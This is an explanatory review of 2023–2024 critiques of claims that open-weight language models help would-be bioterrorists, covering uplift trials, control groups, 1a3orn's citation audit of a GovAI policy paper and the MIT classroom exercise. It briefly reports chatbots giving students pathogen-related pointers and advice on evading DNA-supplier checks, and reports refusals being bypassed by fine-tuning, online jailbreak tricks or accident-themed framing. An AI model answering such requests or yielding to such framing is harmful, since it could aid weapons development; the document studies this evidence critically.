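# Critical reviews of the evidence that open AI models help bioterrorists, 2023–2024

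## The 2023 warnings and what it would take to support them

In 2023 researchers, think tanks, AI companies and politicians warned that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help people with no scientific training make biological weapons. Some companies keep their models on their own servers, while others let the public download them. Several of those who gave the warnings argued that once people can download a model, nobody can stop a terrorist from using it.

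Between November 2023 and December 2024, a handful of reviewers, including academics, think-tank analysts and one anonymous blogger, reexamined the evidence. They mostly found demonstrations that a chatbot could produce worrying text about pathogens. They found very little on whether a person with the chatbot got further than a person with a search engine, and without that comparison nobody can tell whether the model adds to the danger.

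### Open-weight and closed models

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model; Meta's Llama 2 is the most common example in this debate. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through the developer's website or programming interface.

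Writers also call these models "open foundation models" or, more loosely, "open source". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are available, even if the developer keeps the code and training data secret and attaches conditions of use.

Three facts about open release matter for biological weapons.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of their own choosing. This takes far less money and skill than building a model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for training Llama 2 cost around $6 million, an expense that a person who downloads the model avoids. The safeguards on closed models can fail too, because users find wordings that get past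 the refusals ("jailbreaks") and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. But according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by an agency of the US Commerce Department, the developer of a closed model can screen what users send to it, and no equivalent works reliably once the weights are out.

Developers cannot monitor how people use a model on their own computers, because it sends nothing back to the company that made it. Hospitals and banks value this for confidentiality. Some people run open-weight models on rented hosting services instead, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers could arrange some monitoring with those hosts.

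Nobody can recall a model's weights after they are released. A developer can take the files down from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, but existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution.

A company that learns its closed chatbot is giving dangerous help can block the users or withdraw the model, but a mistaken open release cannot be recalled. People who worry about such a mistake therefore want a decision before release, when there is the least evidence about what the model can do. Findings on closed models also bear on that decision, because open models tend to catch up. NTIA expected open models to match leading closed ones within "months or years". *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired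 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that the gap was under a year by November 2025.

### From an intention to an attack

A person who wants to carry out a biological attack has to plan it, obtain an agent (a pathogen or a toxin), produce enough of it, and release it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides the process into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Formulation, which the four steps above leave out, means getting the material into a usable form. An attempt that breaks down at any stage fails, however good the advice on the others.

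Reading helps more with planning a biological attack than with producing the weapon, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. This is practical skill that is hard to put into words, like a baker's sense of when the dough is ready, and people learn it by practice and by working next to someone who already has it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. She told the journalist Louise Matsakis that tacit knowledge matters a great deal in biology because the raw material is so fragile, and that an AI model cannot replicate it. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, wrote that the AI researchers who raised the alarm rarely mentioned such arguments.

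The claim that a chatbot "helps with bioweapons" is incomplete until someone says which stage it helps with. OpenAI's test measured whether people could find and write down the right information, and its researchers said explicitly that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

### Uplift, with an invented example

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI model than without it. The choice of baseline, which is whatever the model is compared with, can decide the result. A researcher might compare an open-weight model with internet search, with a closed model, or with the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Marginal risk is the risk that an open-weight model adds beyond the stated baseline. Kapoor and colleagues based their framework for assessing misuse on marginal risk. NTIA set a demanding standard, counting a risk as marginal only if it exceeded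 all three baselines above.

Suppose a researcher gives 100 volunteers a difficult but harmless planning task and randomly assigns them to two groups of 50. One group can use the internet and a chatbot. The other, the control group, can use only the internet. Ten people succeed with the chatbot and eight without it.

Twenty per cent of the people with a chatbot completed the task, against 16 per cent of the control group, a measured uplift of two people, or four percentage points. Without the control group, the researcher could have truthfully reported the alarming result that ten untrained people completed the task with a chatbot's help. The control group shows that most of them would probably have managed without it.

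The trial produced a null result, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so it does not show that the chatbot helps. If the chatbot made no difference and the same 18 people would have succeeded in either group, splitting the 100 people at random would still put one group ahead by two or more successes about four times in five.

The trial has not shown that the chatbot is useless, either. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 11 points in the control group's favour to 19 points in the chatbot's favour. At the top of that range, the chatbot would have more than doubled the success rate. A trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect only if the chatbot lifts the true success rate from 16 per cent to about 40. Detecting a real gap of four points with the same reliability would take more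 than 1,400 people in each group.

The trial also cannot show whether people who succeed at a planning task would succeed in a laboratory, or whether its result would hold for next year's chatbot. Because the control group had no AI of any kind, the trial cannot show whether releasing the chatbot's weights would be worse than offering it as a closed service.

OpenAI ran a trial along these lines with 100 participants and published it in January 2024. Its researchers found a small improvement that was not statistically significant, and they acknowledged that they could detect only very large effects with that sample. They also noted that the usual statistical tests guard against false positives, while a false negative may do much more harm when the question is whether a model is dangerous. That is a good reason to worry about missing an effect, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists.

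### The warnings

The story starts slightly before June 2023. That spring OpenAI published a "system card" for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks, and listed among them its ability to bring together information that was public but hard to find. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, trace how the concern travelled from there to heads of government. The main warnings, with the models each one was about:

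- June 2023: researchers at MIT, an exercise in which students questioned chatbots, soon a news story in *Science*. Existing models.
- July 2023: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testimony to the US Congress. Models of the near future.
- Summer 2023: an Oxford University researcher, an article in *Vox* with "horrifyingly easy" in its headline. Existing models, to judge by the headline, which named ChatGPT.
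- September 2023: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy paper on open release. Mainly future, more capable models.
- October 2023: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a report on AI and biological weapons. Existing tools, and others not yet mature.
- October 2023: Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a preliminary report for the RAND Corporation. Existing models, with the practical effect left to later research.
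- October 2023: Gopal and colleagues, a preprint on an exercise with a modified Llama 2. A test of an existing model, a conclusion about future ones.
- 1 November 2023: US Vice President Kamala Harris, a speech. Future weapons.
- Early November 2023: political and technology leaders at the UK's AI safety summit, a joint declaration. Potential harm, no particular model.
- January 2024: OpenAI, the trial described above. At most mild help from GPT-4, possibly sizeable help from future systems.
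- July 2024: NTIA, a government report. No uplift from current models, possible risk from future ones.

Most of the 2023 warnings came before anyone had published a study comparing chatbots with the internet as sources of help. When OpenAI's researchers looked for such studies in January 2024, they could name only one, RAND's final report, which had just appeared. The people who warned about existing models in 2023 were therefore relying on what chatbots could say, without a measurement of how much this added to what people could find online.

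A trial of GPT-4 cannot refute a forecast about later models, but a forecast also cannot turn a null result on GPT-4 into a positive one. Forecasters have to show a trend, explain why it will continue, and say at which stage of an attack the better model would help. The forecasts remained relevant in 2025, when several companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence than measuring an uplift.

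### What the US government asked for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6 (Federal Register, 2023), he gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report on powerful models "for which the model weights are widely available". The consultation had to cover the removal of safeguards, the benefits to research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The first example in the definition was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a separate section, Biden commissioned a government assessment of AI and such weapons and a National Academies study of biosecurity.

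Restricting the release of weights was thus a real possibility, and the evidence on biology was one of the main possible justifications. NTIA (2024), published on 30 July 2024 after 332 public comments, recommended that the government monitor the risks and not impose immediate restrictions. Its analysts judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

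They were less consistent on biology. They wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over information on the internet, but said on the same page that the comparison between open models and other sources "remains unclear". The second, more cautious statement fits the evidence of the time better. They also recognized the risk of waiting for proof, since evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after the model was public. The order is now defunct, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

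### The reviewers

In late 2023, 1a3orn, an anonymous technology and science blogger, checked the citations in the GovAI paper and found them unconvincing. Matsakis, then an editor at the news site Semafor, interviewed biosecurity specialists in November 2023 and concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that language models raise the risk. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Batalis distinguished what novices and trained scientists can already do without AI from what AI changes.

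Kapoor, of Princeton, and Bommasani, of Stanford, led a group of 25 authors from 16 organisations, including Meta, who checked seven earlier studies of misuse, one of them on biosecurity, for evidence of marginal risk. Lentzos and her three co-authors compared the claims about chatbots with the history of state weapons programmes and terrorist plots. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the last of the reviews, came out in December 2024 and surveyed the published studies on language models and on specialised biological design tools.

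## One policy paper's footnotes, followed to their sources

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that open release had so far brought large net benefits, but that some models likely to arrive soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. This is the September 2023 GovAI paper in the list of warnings. Its 22 authors, from GovAI, Cambridge, Harvard and elsewhere, state in a note that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

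Biological weapons take up only a few paragraphs of the paper, which also covers cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud, but they matter more to its argument than that suggests. The paper's main concern is "extreme risks", such as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, and its first example is help with building new biological and chemical weapons. It reports no experiment on the subject and instead cites other people's work.

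1a3orn posted the essay *Propaganda or Science* in early November 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. 1a3orn followed every citation in the policy paper that seemed to bear on biological risk, checked whether the cited document contained evidence for the sentence citing it, and concluded that the citations gave readers "an illusion of evidence".

1a3orn treated this paper as a sample of the whole field, on the mistaken grounds that many AI policy people had praised it as good and thoughtful. A commenter pointed out that the four people 1a3orn linked to were all co-authors, and one co-author added that none of them had called it good or thoughtful; he had called it "timely". The commenter still thought the paper was probably an acceptable sample, and the co-author agreed that the criticism of its biology sources was valid.

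### Two tests for the evidence

Before turning to the citations, 1a3orn asked what would have to be true for the danger of biological weapons to justify restricting open-weight models.

Under the Principle of Substitution, there should be evidence that language models can, or will, give people information they cannot easily get elsewhere. A chatbot that explains how to make gunpowder adds no danger, because an encyclopedia and the novel *Blood Meridian* also explain it.

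Under the Blocker Principle, there should be evidence that the lack of this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn compared this with the atomic bomb. People cannot build one because they lack refined uranium, not because they don't know the physics, so governments can control the uranium and leave the physics textbooks alone. If 99.9 per cent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon likewise lay in something other than knowledge, such as growing a large quantity of the material, a model that supplied all the missing knowledge would remove a thousandth of the difficulty. 1a3orn did not claim to know the real proportions, but cited a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford who thinks product development is a far bigger obstacle than basic knowledge.

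Commenters on LessWrong objected that the Principle of Substitution ignores convenience. They argued that small inconveniences deter many people, so a model that removes them could increase the danger without revealing anything new. One commenter compared this to building a web application, which anyone can learn to do in several hours from free online material but can do much more easily by asking ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to the principle as 1a3orn worded it, since the essay allows for "a little inconvenience" and then treats it as negligible. But it doesn't make the sources that Seger and colleagues cited better evidence, because none of those that 1a3orn could inspect measured how much time or effort a chatbot saves.

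The one-thousandth figure in the Blocker Principle is an average over very different people. Information is a small part of what someone with no training or laboratory lacks, but it could be the only thing a trained biologist with a laboratory is missing. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology agreed that trained people were the ones to worry about, but pointed out that they already know how to search the medical literature.

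Seger and colleagues' own paper included an idea close to the Principle of Substitution. In a passage on whether openness helps attackers more than defenders, they borrowed a list of factors from Shevlane and Dafoe. One is "counterfactual possession", which is how likely an attacker would be to get the knowledge anyway. The more likely that is, the less difference publication makes. Seger and colleagues applied the idea to software, where attackers can usually find the bugs themselves, but did not ask how easily an attacker could find the biological information. Answering that would have required the kind of evidence 1a3orn was looking for.

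1a3orn also wanted the benefits of open models counted, arguing that the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, so even a hundred such attacks could be worth it if open models sped up the cure for several kinds of cancer. Several commenters thought anthrax was the wrong comparison, because biosecurity specialists worry most about a pathogen that spreads from person to person, which could kill vastly more people. They also argued that a model good enough to speed up cancer research would probably be good enough to help with viruses. 1a3orn replied that at least one of the papers under review had used anthrax as an example, but agreed that if future open models substantially increased the risk of something like covid, this would be part of a good argument for banning them.

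### The chemistry agents and the Helena statement

1a3orn sorted the citations into background material, documents from AI companies, and scientific papers. The background material includes two papers on chemistry "agents", systems in which a language model works through a task by using other software. Seger and colleagues cited these to support the statement that current models had shown "nascent capabilities in aiding and automating scientific research". 1a3orn describes these capabilities as "great" instead of "nascent", which makes the claim sound bolder than it is in the published text.

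Both agents ran on GPT-4, and 1a3orn objected that human chemists had built most of the expertise into them. The developers of one, ChemCrow, had given the model 17 specialised tools. 1a3orn argued that anyone who can set up such a system probably doesn't need the language model. That overlooks the possibility that an unskilled person could use a system built by someone skilled, and according to Seger and colleagues, ChemCrow's developers thought the agent lowered barriers for non-experts. A stronger complaint is that neither paper contains much reasoning about how much danger the language model adds to the tools around it.

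The other background source is a chairperson's statement from a meeting on AI and biology convened by Helena Biosecurity, part of the think tank Helena. Seger and colleagues cited it for a sentence about "pressing concerns" that AI systems might soon present extreme biological risks. According to 1a3orn, the statement mostly cites government statements, testimony and proposed regulations, so it can show that people are concerned but not that their concern is justified. This matters less because Seger and colleagues cited the statement in a paragraph on narrow AI (software built for a single kind of task, such as drug discovery), which they said there was outside the scope of their paper.

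1a3orn did not discuss an experiment that the paper cites twice, in which Urbina and colleagues showed that AI software for drug discovery could also help design chemical weapons. The experiment concerns neither language models nor biology, so the omission doesn't affect 1a3orn's conclusion. But the sources for the paper's wider claims about AI and weapons were a little stronger than a reader of the essay would think.

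### What OpenAI's system card supports

Seger and colleagues cited the GPT-4 system card for two claims.

They wrote that pre-release tests showed GPT-4 "could re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds". The only matching passage that 1a3orn could find in the system card reports that the model re-engineered some compounds "that were publicly available online" and adds that it could identify mutations that might make a pathogen more harmful. 1a3orn considered this, if anything, evidence that GPT-4 is no threat compared with unrestricted internet access.

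Both sides got something wrong. The policy paper reduces the detail about the internet to the word "known", although readers need that detail to ask whether the model added anything. But a compound being available online does not show that anyone who looks it up can re-engineer it, so the passage is not evidence that GPT-4 adds nothing. 1a3orn also mentioned the mutations but did not answer this point. The passage does not settle whether GPT-4 adds anything beyond the internet, and neither Seger and colleagues nor 1a3orn had the data to settle it.

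Seger and colleagues also wrote that a tester used GPT-4 to generate the formula for a new, unpatented molecule and had it delivered to the tester's house. 1a3orn read the transcript in the system card and found that OpenAI's testers had given GPT-4 a long set of instructions and connected it to a literature search, a chemical database, a program that checks whether a chemical is on sale and a program that plans syntheses. The chemicals GPT-4 ordered were similar to an anti-cancer drug.

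This is a much less alarming story, but Seger and colleagues had not hidden the tools. The sentence just before theirs is about the added risk of combining narrow tools with a general model. The harmlessness of the substance does not count against the demonstration either, since no responsible tester would have ordered a dangerous one. The test shows that a model with the right software attached can get from a request to a purchase. It does not show whether that would shorten the path for someone who wanted a dangerous chemical and would have to set up the same software. 1a3orn thought this hugely unlikely, and correctly noted that the policy paper offers no evidence about it.

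Anthropic's statements held up best. The company wrote that its models, without safeguards, could speed up a bad actor compared with internet access alone, which is at least the right comparison. But Anthropic published only the conclusion, and 1a3orn could not tell whether its experts had spent as long searching the internet as questioning the model. Seger and colleagues included Anthropic's caveat that the effects were "likely small today" early in their paper, but omitted it later when they wrote that tests of the company's Claude 2 model had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks".

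### Sandbrink's essay

The only two sources in the scientific group were the MIT exercise in which students questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic and an essay by Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished language models from biological design tools. Language models mostly make existing knowledge easier to get, which lowers the barrier for people who could not otherwise make a biological weapon. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and can help design new proteins, mostly raise the ceiling of harm that skilled people could cause. The essay contains no experiment. Seger and colleagues cited it for the claim that highly capable models could make it easier for non-experts to get known biological weapons, or could help create new ones.

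Sandbrink described four ways language models might help bioterrorists. They could teach people about the science, help them plan, guide them through laboratory work and fix their mistakes, and eventually run much of the work through laboratory robots.

Sandbrink's argument that language models could teach people to make biological weapons relies on historical cases. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, tried and failed to make such weapons, and one theory is that its chief scientist did not grasp the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. ChatGPT readily explains the difference. Sandbrink suggested that language models might likewise have helped an al-Qaeda scientist and Iraq's weapons programme. But the essay also said, in a sentence 1a3orn highlighted, that it "remains an open question" how much better language models are than search engines at teaching such things.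 Sandbrink also left open how much tacit knowledge matters. 1a3orn concluded that the essay was reasonable speculation and a call for research, but that a reader of the policy paper would expect the citation to have more evidence behind it.

Sandbrink does hedge, as 1a3orn says, but 1a3orn is wrong that Sandbrink "rarely commits to any belief" that language models make biological weapons easier to create. According to the abstract, GPT-4 could already provide information that "removes some barriers" encountered by earlier weapons programmes. Later in the essay, Sandbrink wrote that language models "are already posing biosecurity risks" and that it was critical not to open-source sufficiently powerful ones. Even the paragraph that ends with the open question begins by comparing language models favourably with search engines. 1a3orn also quoted Sandbrink as calling the risks "still largely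 speculative". That phrase isn't in the fourth version of the essay, which ends by calling it "yet uncertain" how far AI will worsen biosecurity risks, so 1a3orn was probably quoting a different version.

Seger and colleagues did not misrepresent Sandbrink's opinion. Their sentence is about what models "could" do, and Sandbrink believed at least that much. But a reader who sees a reference after a claim about weapons will tend to assume that somebody has tested it, and Sandbrink had only given reasons for thinking it plausible. Those reasons are not strong evidence, either. In 2023 a chatbot could explain a cult's mistake, which is impressive, but the cult's chief scientist had a doctorate in virology, and a textbook would have explained the mistake too.

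1a3orn was also unconvinced by Sandbrink's other arguments. One was that if AI assistants make laboratory work look achievable, more groups will try it, and one may succeed. 1a3orn asked why chatbots in particular would create that impression when YouTube videos, textbooks and gene-editing classes for beginners already exist. The argument about robots assumes that terrorists already have an automated laboratory and the materials, in which case 1a3orn thought the language model was unlikely to be the critical part.

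### The trail to a single exercise

For the argument about planning, Sandbrink relied on the MIT exercise. Seger and colleagues also cited the exercise directly, once for the claim that models may reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research and once, in their recommendations, on models that could "materially assist" the development of weapons. According to 1a3orn, the Helena statement cites it too. The policy paper therefore appears to have three separate sources on AI and biology, but all three lead to the same one-hour exercise with no control group, in which students talked to chatbots.

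Other organisations cited the same exercise. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, used it in a paper on catastrophic risks to support a statement that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens.

1a3orn overstates the case in the essay's summary, writing that, apart from Anthropic's statements, the evidence "ultimately rests on" this one exercise. The body of the essay does not support that. OpenAI did its own testing for the system card, the chemistry papers report their own systems, and only one of Sandbrink's four arguments depends on the students. In the conclusion, 1a3orn writes more accurately that "a surprising number" of the citations lead back to the exercise.

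1a3orn's more important argument was that, apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, no step in the chain of citations could have produced the conclusion that open models are fine as far as biology goes. Without a control group, a study gets the same result whether the chatbot told people something new or saved them a few searches. A study that could not have counted against a claim does not support it. 1a3orn found the same gap in a preprint by Gopal and colleagues on a modified Llama 2, published while the essay was in progress. One of the preprint's authors agreed in the comments that a search-engine control would have made the work substantially more rigorous.

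### The charge about funding

1a3orn then followed the money, and this is the part of the essay that caused the most bad feeling. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation associated with the effective altruism movement, had funded most of the people on the trail. According to 1a3orn, it had given:

- about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two authors of the MIT exercise worked;
- $500,000 to Helena;
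- $77,000 to Sandbrink;
- at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety;
- at least $5 million to GovAI.

1a3orn put the total at "at least tens of millions of dollars", but the sums on the list come to about $11 million (two of them are minimums). Most are grants to whole organisations over several years, so they do not show what anyone paid for a particular paper. The Center for AI Safety is on the list because it cited the MIT exercise, not because Seger and colleagues cited it on biology. Sandbrink's link to Open Philanthropy is easy to confirm because he acknowledged its funding of his doctoral research. He also thanked Markus Anderljung, one of the policy paper's 22 authors, for comments on the manuscript, which is common among researchers but does show that the circle was small.

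1a3orn offered two explanations. In the innocent one, Open Philanthropy funded experiments out of curiosity, the researchers happened to leave out control groups, and policy writers then overstated the results. In the other, Open Philanthropy wanted and got science just good enough to cite in a footnote supporting a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn said the truth could lie between the two, and later edited the ending to make it more tentative.

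The replies made it look unlikely that Open Philanthropy had deliberately paid for propaganda. Someone who had worked for eighteen months at a research organisation it funded could remember only one project that the funder had asked for, a set of case studies on standards, and guessed that it had not asked anyone for research on open models and biology. Another commenter noticed that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, whose researcher 1a3orn had cited for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle. A funder buying propaganda would be unlikely to support research on the other side. Others thought that people who work on AI had trusted people who work on biosecurity, taken the headline results at face value and passed them on. 1a3orn called one commenter's less deliberate explanation a reasonable middle position.

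An employee of SecureBio gave a different explanation for why the public evidence was thin. The employee said that biosecurity researchers often base their views partly on examples they think would be dangerous to publish, such as a realistic route by which an amateur could recreate a historical pandemic virus. The employee admitted that this makes mistakes hard to catch, because nobody outside can correct a researcher who has misread a secret example. 1a3orn answered that an organisation seeking laws based on secret information must be "above reproach" in its reasoning and funding, and should pay informed opponents to check its work. The employee replied that governments already base laws about nuclear secrets and spying on what intelligence agencies know.

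Secrecy limits what researchers can publish, but it cannot explain the missing control groups. Researchers could give one group a chatbot and another a search engine, then publish how many people in each group succeeded without publishing the information those people found.

The Effective Altruism Forum, where many of Open Philanthropy's grantees and admirers post, discussed the paper under the title *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (2023). The person who posted the link endorsed only the claims about evidence. A commenter thought it was wrong to ignore the funding charge, calling it "the far more important claim" for that audience, but was not sure whether to agree with it. The charge does not affect the argument about evidence, because an exercise without a control group is equally uninformative whoever funds it.

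### Did the paper call for a ban?

1a3orn's opening line unfairly summarises the policy paper as "arguing that we should ban powerful open source LLMs". Seger and colleagues wanted developers and governments to recognise that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly, at least initially. They recommended that developers thoroughly assess the risks before a release, including what other people could do to the model by fine-tuning it. Developers should also consider alternatives, such as releasing a model in stages or giving vetted researchers special access, and help work out detailed standards for which parts of a model to publish. Governments should supervise open models and enforce safety measures "when stakes are sufficiently high".

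That last recommendation comes closest to a ban. The paper lists liability law, licensing requirements, fines and penalties as possible tools, and elsewhere suggests that governments could require authorisation before the release of large models. A company that released a model without the required licence would be breaking the law. So the paper conditionally supports prohibiting some releases, and 1a3orn did not invent the threat of a ban. But the prohibition would depend on an assessment of each model, and the paper calls for work on its costs and legal feasibility first.

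It also would not have applied to the models of the day. The paper defined a "highly capable" model as one that performs well across a broad range of intellectual tasks, often as well as a human or better. In a footnote to its recommendations, the paper said it did "not claim that existing models are already too risky" and made no predictions about the next generation. It said only that developers must assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back if the risks outweigh the benefits. Another footnote placed the leading models of 2023 at the second of Anthropic's four safety levels. Models at that level might give out dangerous information, but either no more usefully than a search engine or too unreliably to raise the risk significantly. The two sides therefore disagreed little about existing models.

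Several commenters made this point, and one complained that defenders of open models keep attacking a claim about current systems that "nobody serious" makes. Another replied that an author of the Llama 2 preprint had asserted that week that its release had harmed everyone on Earth. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the distinction between current and future models, but argued that the paper shifts between them.

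1a3orn wrote that if Seger and colleagues really made no predictions, their recommendation was close to a tautology, because nobody thinks developers should release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. But they also recommended licensing and standards, which nobody would bother to set up for a remote possibility, and early in the paper they called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to make some extreme risks real.

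Both statements are in the paper. They don't strictly contradict each other, because people can prepare for something without predicting it, as they do when they buy fire insurance. But restricting open models has drawbacks, which the paper discusses at length, and justifying them required some reason to think the danger was likely enough. For biology, that reason was a forecast, and of the sources cited, only Anthropic's claimed to have a measured trend behind it.

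Some commenters thought the forecast was strong enough without the studies. One commenter, who co-wrote the Llama 2 preprint, described the best models as cheap expert tutors, and asked whether anyone confident that they won't help with weapons would also bet that they will have no effect on biological research in the next three to ten years. One supporter of open models agreed that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" would eventually fail as an argument, because AI is becoming useful for nearly everything. But this supporter thought the same was true of paper and electric light, and that the case for restriction needs evidence that AI helps weapon-makers more than it helps everyone else. Another commenter preferred to ask whether a model helps attackers more than defenders.

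1a3orn replied that the essay was not meant to argue against restricting future models. It was about the existing case for restriction, in which people offered as proof things that would be equally true if open models were harmless. This claim is narrower than the essay's title and opening summary suggest, and it is the one the citations support. It would also soon be easier to test. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum mentioned that RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific were already writing up an experiment that compared teams using only the internet with teams that also had a language model.

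## The MIT classroom exercise with chatbots

This often-cited exercise took place in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course called Safeguarding the Future. Soice, Rocha and colleagues described it in a short preprint in June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* "Dual-use" means that people can use the same technology for good or harm. Kevin Esvelt of MIT and SecureBio conceived the exercise to find out whether people with no scientific training could get chatbots to help them cause a pandemic.

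### One hour, three groups

The non-scientists in the class, both students and instructors, split into three groups of three or four. Anyone with graduate-level training in science did not take part. Each group had one hour and one computer to question GPT-4 (up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Google's Bard and several other chatbots, including open-source ones. The groups then reported their findings, and the authors based their paper on those reports.

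Together, the groups obtained the names of four viruses that scientists already regard as pandemic threats. The chatbots outlined how researchers produce such viruses, pointed the students to published laboratory protocols, and gave advice about equipment, suppliers and how to work around a lack of laboratory skill. One group also got advice on avoiding the checks that some suppliers make, although it involved techniques the students did not know.

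The chatbots gave incomplete answers, leaving out an essential requirement for one virus. Soice and colleagues were certain that the smallpox virus would cause a pandemic if released, but judged it out of reach for non-scientists. They thought the easier-to-obtain viruses were unlikely to cause one, which is partly why they considered the paper safe to publish. They wrote that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", but attributed this mainly to limited public knowledge of which viruses could do so.

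Their conclusions are much firmer than their methods justify. In the methods section, they describe "a qualitative classroom exercise" without pre-registration, repeated prompts or detailed records. They open the discussion by claiming that their results "demonstrate that artificial intelligence can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks". In the abstract, they suggest that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

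They made three proposals. Independent experts should test any new model larger than GPT-3 before the public gets access. Developers should remove the most dangerous publications from their training data. By a preliminary estimate, these make up under 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research. Every company that makes DNA to order, or does laboratory work for hire, should check what its customers send.

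The proposal to check DNA orders hardly depends on the exercise, because checks make sense whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook. Removing papers from the training data helps only if a chatbot makes their contents easier to find or use, since the papers would stay online. Soice and colleagues did not propose a ban on releasing model weights. They also did not report which chatbot gave which answer, so readers cannot tell whether the open models were more or less helpful than GPT-4.

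### What the exercise could not measure

No group tried the same task with only a search engine. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn mainly criticized the paper for this, and added that it never discusses how easily someone with no knowledge of the subject could find the same information online. Both points are correct. The closest the paper comes to such a discussion is a remark that the published protocols are "so detailed that there is little need" for a chatbot to go through them with anyone, which if anything supports 1a3orn's criticism.

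Another problem, which 1a3orn did not mention, is that the students could use search engines on their own devices during the hour. Without detailed records, nobody can tell which information came from the chatbots and which came from search.

One of the three groups could easily have served as a control by using search alone, but with three or four people on each side, only a very large difference would have stood out from chance. The students were also unusual novices. The paper describes them as "highly intelligent", and they had already heard experts talk about biological risks, including the idea of a deliberate pandemic.

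Soice and colleagues argued that training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests was not working well enough. The chatbots usually answered freely. Two groups got past the occasional refusal with tricks they had found online, and the third, which phrased its questions as worries about laboratory accidents, met no refusals. This argument doesn't need a control group using Google, because it is only about whether the chatbots' refusals work.

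### How the wording grew

The Center for AI Safety made the strongest claim about the exercise, writing that chatbots can give "step-by-step instructions about how a person could create" the deadliest known pathogens. The chatbots gave the students only explanations and links to instructions that scientists had already published, and the hour ran out before anyone could ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol. The Center also wrote that AIs "will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism". A class of a dozen people can't establish that, but the Center was following its source closely, because the MIT paper's abstract contains much the same forecast.

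Seger and colleagues, in the GovAI paper, were more careful about tense and wrote mostly about what models could do. But they cited the exercise to support the claim that models could "reduce the human expertise required" for research such as gain-of-function work, which alters a pathogen and may make it more transmissible or dangerous. Nobody in the class did any research, and the exercise's authors say the laboratory techniques were beyond the students.

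Helena's statement and the journal *Science* also mentioned the exercise. Policy papers that repeated the preprint's claim left out the authors' warning, which appeared in the methods section at the end, that this was a classroom exercise.

Claims about the exercise eventually became more modest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites it only in lists of works that raise the concern that AI could help bioterrorists. Several of the paper's authors work at SecureBio, which employed two of the MIT authors. Unlike the MIT exercise, the 2026 study had a control group.

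### Novices with and without a model

Zhang and colleagues gave people with little or no experience of laboratory biology eight sets of difficult questions and in silico (computer-based) tasks. The control group could use the internet but no language models, including the AI summaries above Google's search results. The other group could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

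Ten people from backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks, each working either only with the models or only without them. Participants had far more time than the MIT students, from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

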